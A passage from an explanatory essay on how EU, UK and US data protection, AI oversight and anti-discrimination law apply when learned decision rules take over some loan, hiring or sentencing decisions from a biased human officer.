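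Neither consent nor contractual necessity suits a partial takeover well. A bank can hardly argue that it needs a rule to decide applications when its officer decides most of them. And if the bank asks applicants for consent, those who refuse go to the officer, whose bias the rules were meant to correct.

EU lawmakers may remove the first of these obstacles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that, according to AK Europa, would move away from the general ban. But the digital rights network EDRi noted in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' governments appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 in their first compromise text. A later draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the right in Article 22 but appears to clarify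 the exception for contracts, so that a bank, for example, could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision.

The governments agreed their final position in October 2026, but negotiations must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The current Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a change.

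The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. In most cases the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a bank could meet this duty by having trained staff monitor the rules and switch them off if necessary.

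That duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. AuFair's rules would probably count as AI under the Act because an algorithm learns them from data. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it might not apply if loan officers had written the same three rules themselves.

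The United Kingdom now allows solely automated decisions by default under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, reversing its earlier default, as Sargeant and colleagues explain. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex. Data protection law would therefore let the lender's rules decide loans without review, as long as they don't use such data. But the lender shouldn't send requests for human intervention to the officer whose bias the rules correct.

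Readable rules make it easier to explain a decision. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has clarified that people are entitled to enough information to verify the link between the method and the result. A bank could meet that standard by showing an applicant the rule. In the United Kingdom, people now have a right to an explanation of the logic only for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an applicant refused by the officer has no such right.

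The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but courts have set limits in particular fields. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own judgement and did not base the sentence on the score alone. A rule that decided sentences by itself would not meet those conditions. Federal law also requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which a readable rule can supply.

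### May a rule favour one group?

Even a rule that is legally allowed to decide cases alone can be unlawful if it discriminates. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Sargeant and colleagues quote the judge Lady Hale as saying that "however benign the motives of the people involved, the law admits of no defence". Direct discrimination also includes using a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy corresponds to being female.

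"Wife" is about as close to such a criterion as a rule can get. If a lender adopted a rule like the one in Adult, a married man whom the officer refused could point to a married woman with the same education and finances whom the rule approved. The lender couldn't defend itself by showing that the rule had narrowed the gap. The Act has a narrow exception for proportionate action to overcome a group's disadvantage, but the lender would have to show that its rule qualified.

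EU law also prohibits sex discrimination in access to goods and services and leaves limited room for positive action. So the safest course in either place is to remove sex, and conditions that amount to it, from the candidate rules before the search begins. That may leave a larger gap, and Wang and Saar-Tsechansky did not test how small it could become without the condition about wives.

In the United Kingdom, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can then defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Correcting an officer's bias is plausibly a legitimate aim. To show that the rule is proportionate, the lender would need evidence that the officer treats deserving women worse, that the rule helps, and that no alternative would work as well while discriminating less. An estimate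 based on as few labels as AuFair's smallest tests used would be weak evidence even of the officer's bias.

Measuring the gap requires data on which groups people belong to, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also delayed the oversight duty, extends a narrow permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission now covers organisations that use high-risk AI systems as well as those that supply them. But it concerns bias connected with AI systems, and it isn't clear that a bank could rely on it to measure a loan officer's bias before adopting any rules.

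American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to one group from a neutral practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and the rule about wives uses both characteristics. Since 1991, Congress has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on hiring tests. An employer therefore couldn't use separate cut-offs like those Hardt and colleagues tried on credit scores.

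The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have qualified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to everyone.

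That distinction favours neutral rules that the bank adopts in advance over rules that name a group. But AuFair would select a neutral rule partly because it helps women, and it is unsettled whether selecting a rule for that reason is disparate treatment.

The federal government has retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop disparate impact from its lending rules. An order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers over disparate impact. Lenders now face less federal pressure to correct the effects of neutral practices, but they still risk a disparate treatment claim if a correction names a group. They also still have a legal reason to deal with a loan officer who refuses women because they are women, since that is disparate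 treatment too.

### Can an organisation send similar people down two tracks?

Sargeant and colleagues examined a related arrangement under UK law, in which a model advises officers but withholds its uncertain predictions. Officers therefore decide some applications with the model's help and others without it. If a group has thinner credit histories, more of its members get decisions made without the model, so they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The researchers argue that this is a legal disadvantage in itself, even between two people who are equally likely to repay.

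They prefer a system that shows every prediction and marks the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, because everyone then goes through the same process. An organisation that withheld predictions instead would have to explain why flags, or better estimates of uncertainty for each group, weren't enough.

Partial takeover separates people more sharply, because applicants covered by the rules never reach the officer. The complaint would be strongest if the rules took over routine approvals that went mostly to men and left women waiting for a biased officer. If the rules instead covered mainly the women an officer undervalues, men would face the delay and could complain.

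The lender could reply that showing the officer flagged advice is less effective than a takeover. Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags for legal reasons, and they accept that flags may not improve decisions. They particularly worry about officers who reject favourable but uncertain predictions, since an officer who does this more often for one group would harm the people the flag was meant to protect. A takeover prevents such rejections, but the lender would have to prove that this makes a difference with its own officers.

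### Would adding a reviewer solve the problem?

Having a person approve each of the rules' answers is an obvious response to the limits on automated decisions, but it turns those answers into advice if the person can reject them before they take effect. In the original lending example, if the same officer reviewed the rule's answers and accepted a random half of those the officer disagreed with, the gap would be 11 points instead of 2.

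If the reviewer approves everything, the correction still takes effect, but the lender may lose the legal benefit of having a reviewer. The UK test is whether there is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and under the SCHUFA ruling a score can count as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that people may rubber-stamp a computer's answer because they lack the time, context or skill to judge it, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

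Sargeant and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to record whether they agreed with the model and why. They think this is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping, but they want more research on which records improve decisions. They also point out that UK data protection law rewards a lender for adding a person to the decision, while UK equality law holds the lender responsible if that person brings the bias back.

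Review on request suits partial takeover better. The rule decides, and if the applicant objects, a person who didn't make the earlier decisions reviews the case. Few people object to an approval, so a lender whose rules only approve would have little to review. It would also avoid automated refusals, the decisions most likely to end in a legal challenge. But it couldn't use negative rules to correct an officer who approves too many people from one group.

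### Who answers for a wrong decision?

The officer can't reasonably answer for an application that never reached them. Responsibility lies with the organisation that chose to let the rules decide. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when an organisation buys a system, the supplier has often already made many of the important choices about it. The buyer still has legal duties. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on whoever determines why and how to use the personal data, which here is the bank.

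Public bodies in the United Kingdom have an additional duty to consider equality before they act. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that the duty begins when a public body buys a system and continues while the system is in use. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.

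Readable rules make it easier to assign responsibility within an organisation. A bank can record who approved each rule, on what evidence, and when someone last checked it. If a rule grants loans to people who can't repay, the person who approved it can explain why and withdraw it. The loan officer remains responsible for applications that no rule covers.

Judges and other officials have less freedom to hand over decisions. A British official who has discretion under the law generally has to remain open to exceptions, and a rule that decides every covered case without review may unlawfully restrict that discretion. Legislators can avoid the problem by writing the rule into law, as New York's did with bail reform, and they answer to voters for the results.
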